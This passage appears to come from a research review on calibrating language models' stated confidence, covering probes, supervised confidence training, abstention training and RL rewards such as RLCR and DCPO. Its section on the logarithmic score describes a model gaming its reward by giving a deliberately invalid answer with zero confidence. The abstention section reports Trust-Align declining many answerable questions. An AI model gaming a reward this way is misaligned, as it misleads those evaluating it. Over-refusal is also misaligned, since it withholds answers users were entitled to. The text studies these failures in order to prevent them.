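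The record probably works by showing the model that it tends to be overconfident. Fang and colleagues also tried a score of $c - 0.25$ for a right answer and $-(c - 0.25)$ for a wrong one. They call this rule strictly proper, but like PPO-C's reward it is linear in the stated confidence, so the expected score is highest at full confidence for any answer that is more likely right than wrong. ECE was only 0.011 higher on average with this rule, so the exact incentives in the game seem to matter little. The method needs correct answers for the practice questions but not for the new ones.

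### What a probe detects

None of these repairs clearly shows that models have good discrimination that their reports don't reflect. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using a probe fitted to the activations of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, at the point where the model has finished reasoning but not yet given its answer. Though trained only on TriviaQA, the probe was also much better calibrated than stated confidence on three other sets of factual questions. On EntityQuestions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.014 and 0.91 for the probe.

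A probe learns from thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, an advantage the model lacks. Its success shows that the activations contain useful information, but doesn't show that the model can use it. The probe also worked on new question sets, which weakens this objection because it can't just have memorized what right answers to TriviaQA look like. But on mathematics problems, only the probe's ranking carried over, and its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

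The probe mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.65. Picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as picking the most common answer. The probe also failed to detect mistakes the model made consistently. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer in all four orders of the options, the probe gave that answer an average confidence of 67%.

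#### Information before the answer

A probe may partly be detecting how hard the question is, which it can do before the model starts to answer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted success on mathematics problems from activations at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based only on the words in the problem. By using such predictions to choose a model for each problem, they matched the accuracy of their best model on MATH at up to 70% lower cost.

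The same activations predicted how hard a problem is for people better than how often the model would solve it. On competition problems, the correlation between a probe's ranking and the true one was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort went from low to high, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information was still present but harder for a linear probe to read. Damani and colleagues also got weak results from a linear probe on their RLVR-trained model.

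#### Is the information the model's own?

If a probe detects only how difficult a question is, a probe trained on another model's activations should work just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict one model's correctness from either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. Overall, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. This matches the earlier finding that a model's difficulty estimates are about as informative about another model as about itself.

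However, the models succeeded or failed together on 75% to 80% of the questions, which could hide any private information. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that only one model got right. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics. A model may have some private evidence of whether it has retrieved a fact, but its chance of solving a mathematics problem seems to depend on features that other models can also detect.

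A stronger model can make up for lacking private information about the model it is judging. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict each other's correctness and their own on MMLU. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did.

#### Truth or self-judgement?

A probe trained to detect whether a model's answer is correct may also be detecting whether the model judges it correct, because the two usually agree. Lu (2026) separated them in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* by asking four instruction-tuned models to judge their own answers. The cases that distinguished the two were right answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right.

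Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average activations behind wrong answers from those behind right ones, without using the models' judgements. In all eight tests that fitted this direction to mathematics and applied it to questions about films, or the reverse, it ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected. A direction that tracked truth should do the opposite. When Lu estimated separate directions for truth and for self-judgement, only the self-judgement direction carried over to the other subject. The tests used only cases in which the model was at least 70% sure of its judgement, so they don't show how often a model's judgement conflicts with the truth.

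This result partly supports the view that self-knowledge is present but badly reported. The model has access to the signal the probe reads and can express it by answering yes or no. But that signal is the model's estimate of whether its answer is correct, and reporting the estimate more accurately can't fix it when it is wrong. That may be why Xi and colleagues' probe failed on confident mistakes.

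### Whether the information reaches the output

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gives a clear example of information that a model contains but doesn't report. The study tested Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on multi-step arithmetic problems, some with false intermediate results inserted. A probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Yet the models' stated confidence clustered at two values, and answers were about equally likely to be wrong at either value.

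The same probe, which Goel and colleagues had trained to detect false intermediate results, was near chance at predicting whether one would lead to a wrong final answer. Detecting a problem in the input is different from predicting whether the answer will be right, though a probe trained on final answers might do better at the second task.

Other evidence suggests that stated confidence is more closely tied to the answer than Miao and Ungar's perpendicular directions imply. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models form an evaluation while they answer, before anyone asks for a rating, and retrieve it when they state their confidence. This evaluation contains information that token probabilities don't. The two results are compatible if a model has little to draw on when it rates a problem it hasn't attempted, as in Miao and Ungar's rating-only prompt, but has a useful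 evaluation once it has answered.

According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence greatly improved its calibration while leaving the overall structure of its activations nearly unchanged in every layer. The training seems to have sharpened a confidence signal that was already in the pretrained model. Developers may therefore have to train a model to report its confidence even when it already contains much of the information it needs to do so.

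## Supervised training on confidence reports

The most direct way to train stated confidence is to show a model many of its own answers, each followed by the confidence it should have given. Pretraining is a poor substitute because the confidence statements in human text describe what people know. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) noted that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. Copying human confidence would have made it overconfident in arithmetic and underconfident about security.

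Nobody knows the right confidence for a single answer, because an answer key shows only whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers have to get the target confidence from somewhere else or find a loss that doesn't need one.

### Early experiments

Lin and colleagues divided arithmetic problems into narrow types, partly by the number of digits, and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They used that average accuracy as the target confidence for every answer of that type. Some labels were bound to be wrong. For example, GPT-3's answer to 10 × 10 might get a low label because most two-digit multiplications were hard for it. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and kept its original answers fixed, so only its confidence could change.

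The results on other kinds of arithmetic were mixed. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, stated confidence had a better Brier score (0.220) than token probabilities (0.374) or a constant confidence fitted to the training problems (0.341). On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104). The model was underconfident on the questions with several answers. Its median accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on these, but its confidence did not rise enough to match.

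Fifty examples in the prompt calibrated GPT-3 almost as well as fine-tuning on all 10,000. This suggests that GPT-3 could already estimate its chances of answering correctly to some extent and mainly lacked a way to report them.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues labelled each answer only as right or wrong. The model reads a question with a proposed answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is its confidence. Right-or-wrong labels are enough to teach intermediate levels of confidence because the usual training loss is a proper scoring rule. They trained LLaMA-2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 20,000 graded answers, though 1,000 were enough to beat methods that used no such training. On an open-ended version of MMLU, fine-tuning the weakest model they tried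 gave a much higher AUROC than prompting the best.

They also checked whether the training had to change the model. A small network that read the activations of a frozen model beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required adjusting the model itself with LoRA. This adjustment needed a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. Removing the penalty raised average ECE from 0.108 to 0.299, while AUROC fell only from 0.72 to 0.70.

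### Consistency as the target

Steyvers and colleagues gave each question its own target, based on sampling consistency, the share $s$ of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. This share is usually too high to serve as a confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, agreement among eight samples in ten might go with an accuracy of only 35%. They therefore looked up $a(s)$, the actual accuracy on all questions with the same level of agreement, and set the target to

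$$\hat c = a(s) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small random number between −0.05 and 0.05. The model then learned to write its most common answer followed by this target. After training, it could state a confidence with a single answer and no longer needed repeated sampling.

The random number made the model's confidence more finely graded. GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA when trained with it and 12 when trained without it, but ECE and AUROC were about the same.

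Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA, separately and together. When GPT-4.1-mini was trained on one dataset and tested on new questions from it, its ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17. Its accuracy rose by only 0.01, with a confidence interval that included zero. On GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 while accuracy stayed at 21%.

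So the model became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but no better at answering. This is the reverse of the RLVR experiments, where accuracy rose and AUROC fell, and it is strong evidence that capability and self-knowledge can change separately. Accuracy did not change because the model trained on its own most common answers, whether or not they were right, which taught it no new facts.

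The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on all three sets together. The last three rows cover subjects it had not trained on: common misconceptions, medicine and law.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30% → 33% | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 21% → 20% | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 49% → 48% | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
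| TruthfulQA | 81% → 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA | 69% → 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| LegalBench | 58% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

The drop in ECE on the first three sets looks more impressive than it is. Steyvers and colleagues removed many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, to keep high agreement from dominating the training data. This left mostly questions that were hard for the model, and an overconfident model has an especially high ECE on such questions. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 46% of the full GSM8K set but only 23% of the test questions. A constant confidence of about 21% would also have given an ECE near zero on the test questions, so the AUROC results matter more.

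The choice of hard training questions probably also explains why ECE got worse on TruthfulQA. The model had learned its confidence levels on questions it mostly got wrong, but it answered most TruthfulQA questions correctly. Lin and colleagues' model became underconfident in the same situation. Llama's ECE on TruthfulQA rose too, from 0.08 to 0.18.

Llama's other results were broadly similar but less clear-cut. On MMLU-Pro, its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.73, but its accuracy also rose, from 38% to 45%, so part of the AUROC gain may come from the questions having become easier for the model. The GSM8K result is easier to interpret because AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.83 while accuracy fell by one percentage point. AUROC barely changed on TriviaQA.

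In unfamiliar subjects, Llama trained on all three sets improved most on MetaMedQA, where AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.71 and accuracy stayed at 62%. Griot and colleagues, who built that benchmark, claimed that language models lack the metacognition medicine requires, and this result weakens their claim. But Steyvers and colleagues scored the whole benchmark together, so their results don't show whether training helped the models choose "I don't know" on the unanswerable questions.

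Variety in the training questions mattered. After confidence training on GSM8K alone, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.75 to 0.71. After training on TriviaQA alone, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6%, so narrow confidence training can also damage capability.

#### What the correct answers contribute

Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw consistency, without converting it into observed accuracy. This version never used the answer key. On GSM8K, its AUROC was slightly higher than the main version's (0.79 vs. 0.76), but its ECE was 0.37 instead of 0.04. Across all tests on familiar subjects, the conversion lowered ECE by 0.27 and left AUROC unchanged.

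The improvement in discrimination therefore came entirely from the model's own behaviour. Correct answers were needed only to set the overall level of confidence. This supports the view that the model has self-knowledge but reports it badly, since the training gave it no outside information about which answers were right.

The trained model's single statement also captured most of the information in the ten samples. On the GSM8K test questions, it had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.80 for consistency across the samples. On TriviaQA, it did better than consistency, at 0.83 against 0.79, so the model may have learned to use other evidence as well.

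### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

If training improves a model's general sense of what it knows, it should also help with other judgements about that knowledge. To test this, Steyvers and colleagues showed a model two questions and asked which one it was more likely to answer correctly. They trained it to pick the question it answered more consistently.

This training improved performance on the task it targeted. In familiar subjects, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the consistency ranking 12 percentage points more often. Among pairs where it got exactly one question right, it picked that question 5 percentage points more often. But the improvement didn't carry over to rating single answers. After a model was trained on comparisons, the average AUROC of its ratings on the three unfamiliar subjects was 0.02 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A model trained on ratings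 didn't get better at comparisons either.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that a model learns the two tasks as separate routines, but there are other possible explanations. In the rating task, the model answered first and then gave its confidence. In the comparison task, it chose between the questions before answering either, so it had an answer to judge only in the rating task. The main test of transfer also changed the subject along with the task. When GPT-4.1-mini trained on comparisons and rated its answers in familiar subjects, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.60 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.75 to 0.78 on TriviaQA. Llama showed no consistent benefit.

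Training on both tasks together gave better results than training on ratings alone. In the unfamiliar subjects, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's average AUROC by a further 0.03 and lowered its ECE by 0.04. On MetaMedQA, AUROC reached 0.79 and ECE fell to 0.15. Llama's ratings improved by similar amounts, but its comparisons were worse than after comparison training alone, with 66% agreement instead of 69%. Joint training probably used more examples in total, which could account for some of the benefit.

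### A loss on confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid targets altogether. Their method, also called ConfTuner, lets the model answer a question once and looks at the probabilities it gives to the possible confidence numbers. If $q_i$ is the probability of writing the number $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

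$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

The loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its confidence number at random from its own probabilities. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Always writing "70" gives an average score of 0.21, always writing "100" gives 0.30, and alternating between "60" and "80" gives 0.22. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. This is because the expected loss is a weighted average of the individual numbers' expected Brier scores, and the number closest to the true chance has the lowest expected score.

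Each training question needs only one answer, marked right or wrong. Li and colleagues used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four datasets the models had not trained on (GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
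|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.8% → 57.5% | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.7% → 56.1% | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 53.9% → 53.3% | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

AUROC rose in all three models while accuracy fell slightly, so easier questions can't explain the improvement. Steyvers and colleagues also found that discrimination improved without any increase in capability.

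A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration in practice. Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on, fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. The proof applies to the best possible model, and a short run of LoRA training may stop well before reaching it. The choice of training questions mattered again. When Llama was trained on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.60, no better than before training.

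#### How much the frozen model already contains

Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with a single linear layer applied to the last activations of the frozen Llama model. The average AUROC over the five sets was 0.59 for the original model's stated confidence, 0.66 for the linear layer and 0.67 for ConfTuner. The linear layer therefore achieved most of the gain without changing the model, as the readout view predicts.

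Adjusting the whole model helped mainly on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, the linear layer and ConfTuner both scored 0.74, but on GSM8K the linear layer scored 0.65 and ConfTuner 0.70. This fits the earlier finding by Kapoor and colleagues that frozen activations are often not enough to produce confidence estimates that remain reliable on new kinds of questions. These scores don't show how much the adjusted model has learned about its own accuracy, as opposed to the difficulty of questions in general.

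ConfTuner also improved confidence reports given before an answer, although its training did not include them. Llama's average AUROC in that test rose from 0.59 to 0.64. So the order of answer and confidence is unlikely to be the whole reason Steyvers and colleagues saw no transfer from ratings to comparisons.

### Models trained to abstain

Many developers would rather have a model say "I don't know" than state a low confidence percentage. Training for this can change both the model's ability to recognise what it can't answer and the level of doubt at which it declines to answer. Abstention can look much better even when only that level of doubt has changed.

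Some results are encouraging. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) estimates what a model knows by repeated sampling, as Steyvers and colleagues do, and uses the estimate to scale how strongly the model learns from each example. The trained model could admit ignorance and kept its accuracy on questions it could answer.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) used reinforcement learning after an initial round of supervised training. The model gains a point for a correct answer and loses one for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question. It is also rewarded for declining an unanswerable question, with most of that reward depending on whether it explains what is missing. On the paper's own test, training raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct declined from 9.4% to 68.1%. The share of answerable questions it wrongly declined rose only slightly,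 from 18.8% to 20.4%, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. When trained without the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model wrongly declined 36.2% of them.

These gains were on questions from the same sources as the training data. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests abstention in a different setting, the video game Minecraft. The benchmark has 700 questions whose answers were in the game's wiki by the end of March 2025 and 300 about features documented later. Before each answer, a program retrieves five passages from the older version of the wiki and adds them to the prompt. For example, a model asked about copper horse armor sees passages about iron and gold armor and should say that it doesn't have the answer.

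Across 27 models, larger ones answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to how often they correctly abstained. Without retrieved passages, turning on thinking mode significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and increased it in none. In more than half of the lost abstentions, the model instead claimed that the thing in the question didn't exist. This is further evidence that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring self-knowledge, although thinking had no consistent effect when the models had passages to read.

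Thakur and colleagues also tested Abstain-R1 and two versions of Trust-Align, a model that other researchers had trained by preference optimization to answer only from retrieved documents. Correct abstention rose from 35.7% in the original 3-billion-parameter model to 89.3% in Trust-Align 3B. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its overall answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. It scored 52.2% on the questions it attempted, while the original model attempted nearly all the answerable questions and scored 50.3% on those.

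Signal detection theory can separate the two effects. If declining an unanswerable question counts as a hit and declining an answerable one as a false alarm, the published rates give a $d'$ for each model. The calculation assumes that the model's doubt is normally distributed, with the same spread on both kinds of question.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | $d'$ |
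|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 2% | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 4% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 1.8 |

By this measure, both Trust-Align models became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, and they declined to answer far more of both kinds. Abstain-R1 improved somewhat over the original model with the same prompt, but the prompt alone accounted for most of the rise in abstention.

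The comparison is a little unfair to Trust-Align, which learned to decline whenever the documents don't contain the answer, because this benchmark also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. But the program had retrieved the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing passages can explain only a small part of the 395 refusals. Trust-Align 3B also hadn't picked out the questions that its original model would have got wrong. The original model scored 43.2% on the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined and about 57% (calculated from the overall figures) on the rest. Trust-Align 3B scored only 52.2% on the questions it answered. A user of Trust-Align 3B would have lost many correct answers and avoided only slightly more mistakes than with random refusals.

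## Reinforcement learning that also rewards calibrated confidence

Supervised training on confidence reports mostly teaches a model to judge answers it would have given anyway. Damani and colleagues train the answers and the confidence together. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the reward used in RLVR. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then a short analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

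$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary correctness reward, and the second is the Brier score of a single answer. At 60% confidence, the total reward is 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one. At full confidence, these become 1 and −1.

### Why honest confidence earns the most

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model's average reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Under RLVR, the average would be 0.60 whatever confidence it stated, so the reward would give it no incentive to report uncertainty.

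For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the expected reward for any answer is highest when the stated confidence matches the probability that the answer is right. That reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. PPO-C's reward lacks the first property because it is linear in the stated confidence.

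A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, this earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.09 on average. The weight on correctness is only just large enough to ensure that the honest attempt earns more. If a right answer earned half a point instead of a full one, the average reward for an honest attempt would be $p(p - 0.5)$, where $p$ is its chance of success, and any attempt with less than a 50% chance would earn less than a deliberate mistake.

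Damani and colleagues also continued training an RLVR model on the Brier term alone, with no reward for correctness. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers and report zero confidence in them.

### How the logarithmic score can fail

The logarithmic score is proper too, but it doesn't combine safely with a correctness reward. With honest confidence, the average reward becomes

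$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, earns 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average. An honest attempt needs about a 65% chance of being right to score higher than a deliberate mistake. Raising the weight on correctness narrows the range in which the deliberate mistake scores higher but can't eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

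Damani and colleagues tested whether a model would exploit this by training Qwen2.5-7B on a guessing game. Each of five options had a hidden probability, and the model saw up to five random draws before predicting the next one. It could also answer −1, which was never right, and report a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic score, the model learned to answer −1 nearly every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. Under the Brier score, it made real predictions, got 34.4% of them right and had an ECE of 0.02.

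The collapse did not happen on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version was 59.5% accurate and the Brier version was 62.1% accurate. Damani and colleagues think whether it happens depends on the data and the size of the model. The game also made cheating unusually easy because the prompt told the model about the invalid answer.

### Results on HotpotQA and other questions

HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs, which the prompt supplies along with several irrelevant ones. For training, Damani and colleagues removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 such questions, then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, MATH-500, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and GPQA.

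The table includes three other ways of getting confidence from the RLVR model. One is a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the answer is right from the question and the RLVR model's response. Another is a linear probe on the RLVR model's activations. The third is the average probability of the answer's tokens.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
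|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLVR with probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLVR, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

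The RLVR and RLCR models were about equally accurate on HotpotQA, so the difference in AUROC is good evidence that RLCR made the model better at judging its own answers. The RLVR model stated nearly full confidence every time.

But the RLVR model still had some of the relevant information. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.78 on GSM8K, 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.72 on HotpotQA, the last slightly higher than RLCR's stated confidence. This fits the view that the knowledge is present but badly reported, at least for these questions. On TriviaQA, however, token probabilities were no better than chance (0.50), while RLCR's stated confidence reached 0.73. RLCR therefore did more than put existing token probabilities into words.

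RLCR's calibration was much less reliable outside HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, where the model got only 12% right, its ECE was 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right but had an ECE of 0.30, mostly because it was underconfident. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.09 at that accuracy. The RLVR model's ECE there was only 0.09, because it was nearly certain, as usual, and the questions were easy. Its AUROC was still 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

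The model's confidence levels could also contradict each other. If it answers "Paris" with 70% confidence in one attempt and "Rome" with 60% in another, the total is 130%, although only one answer can be right. Such totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other datasets. The RLVR model's totals were even higher.

When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, RLVR and RLCR were again about equally accurate (72.9% and 72.7%). RLCR had a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.47) and a lower ECE (0.10 against 0.26). The separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78), but it requires training and running a second model.

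RLCR matched the classifier after a short supervised stage in which the model learned from 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This stage raised the model's AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 but lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. When the prompt included a one-sentence instruction not to do this, accuracy rose to 49.8%.

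#### The reward and the written analysis

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, so either could explain the improvement in calibration. Damani and colleagues tested the two separately on HotpotQA. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and some from the analysis.

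They also tried a simpler reward that gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake. This trains a model to judge whether its chance of success is above 50%, but not how far above. When they asked the trained model to state its confidence and told it not to abstain, its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.61 and its ECE was 0.31.

The results held in other models, though the gains in discrimination were smaller. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.58 after RLCR and 0.51 after RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.58 after RLCR and 0.53 after RLVR, and RLCR's ECE was still 0.23. For each model, the two methods' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

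### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that combining both aims in one reward sets them against each other. For a single question, let $J_{\text{acc}}$ be the model's chance of answering correctly and $C$ its average confidence over the responses it might give. Let $\ell$ be a loss that measures the mismatch between $C$ and $J_{\text{acc}}$, and let $J_{\text{cal}} = -\ell$. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights to improve it fastest. Ma and colleagues prove that

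$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(a, q) < 0.$$

A negative value means the two directions partly oppose each other. The product weights changes by their effect on the model's probabilities. The theorem assumes that the model is overconfident on the question, that it is more confident on average in its right responses than in its wrong ones, and that the loss grows as confidence rises further above accuracy. The proof also treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient.

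That last assumption matters a lot. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, stating 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, so its average confidence is 85%. It could lower that average by giving the wrong response more often, which is the conflict the theorem describes. But if its accuracy rises to 60%, its average confidence rises only to 86%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 35 points to 26. So when the calculation allows accuracy to change, becoming more accurate also improves calibration.

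RLCR uses a different loss, which compares the confidence in each response with whether that response was right. In the example, the penalty is 0.01 for a right response and 0.64 for a wrong one, so the calibration term also favours right responses. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RLCR must lose accuracy.

RLCR could still reinforce wrong reasoning because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the score for a confidence number also affects the reasoning before it. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, seven with 90% confidence and one with 50%. Under RLVR, the model would learn nothing from them. Under RLCR, the cautious response scores −0.25 and the others −0.81. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the cautious response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct response among eight would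 get under RLVR. The update strengthens its wrong reasoning along with its lower confidence.

Damani and colleagues left out this division. Without it, the cautious response in the same example would get a push of only 0.49, while a lone right answer with 90% confidence would get 1.58. This could partly explain why they saw so little loss of accuracy.

#### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

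Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), uses two rewards. The reasoning and answer tokens get the ordinary correctness reward, and only the confidence tokens get a calibration reward. The confidence target is halfway between the response's own result (1 or 0) and the accuracy of the whole group of responses. If two responses in eight are right, the target is 0.625 for a right response and 0.125 for a wrong one. Including the group average makes the target less noisy, since one response can succeed or fail by luck.

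The confidence reward is $-|q - \text{target}|$, which brings back the problem with using plain distance as a penalty. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell which of its responses are right. The targets are 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. The best policy is then to state 85% every time, which is overconfident. With squared distance, the best policy would be to state 70%. Ma and colleagues prove that decoupled training gives the right average confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, which this reward is not.

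Nevertheless, DCPO did well in their experiments with Qwen3-8B. On the five sets of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as GRPO's 60.4%. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model's stated confidence and 0.372 for GRPO's. RLCR's ECE was almost as low, at 0.139, but its accuracy was only 56.5%. DCPO also had better discrimination than RLCR on the sets with the hardest problems. On the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, its AUROC was 0.95, compared with RLCR's 0.62.

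The loss of accuracy under RLCR is less clear than these averages suggest. GRPO's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4% when the model was also prompted to state its confidence, less than a percentage point above RLCR's. The largest gap was on the 2024 AIME, where RLCR got 32.8% right and GRPO 42.5%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the two were nearly equal.

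Other researchers have repeated the comparison. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times with each method, and two smaller models once with each. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also used Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The table shows accuracy on mathematics. The test sets differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

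| Study and model | Correctness reward only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
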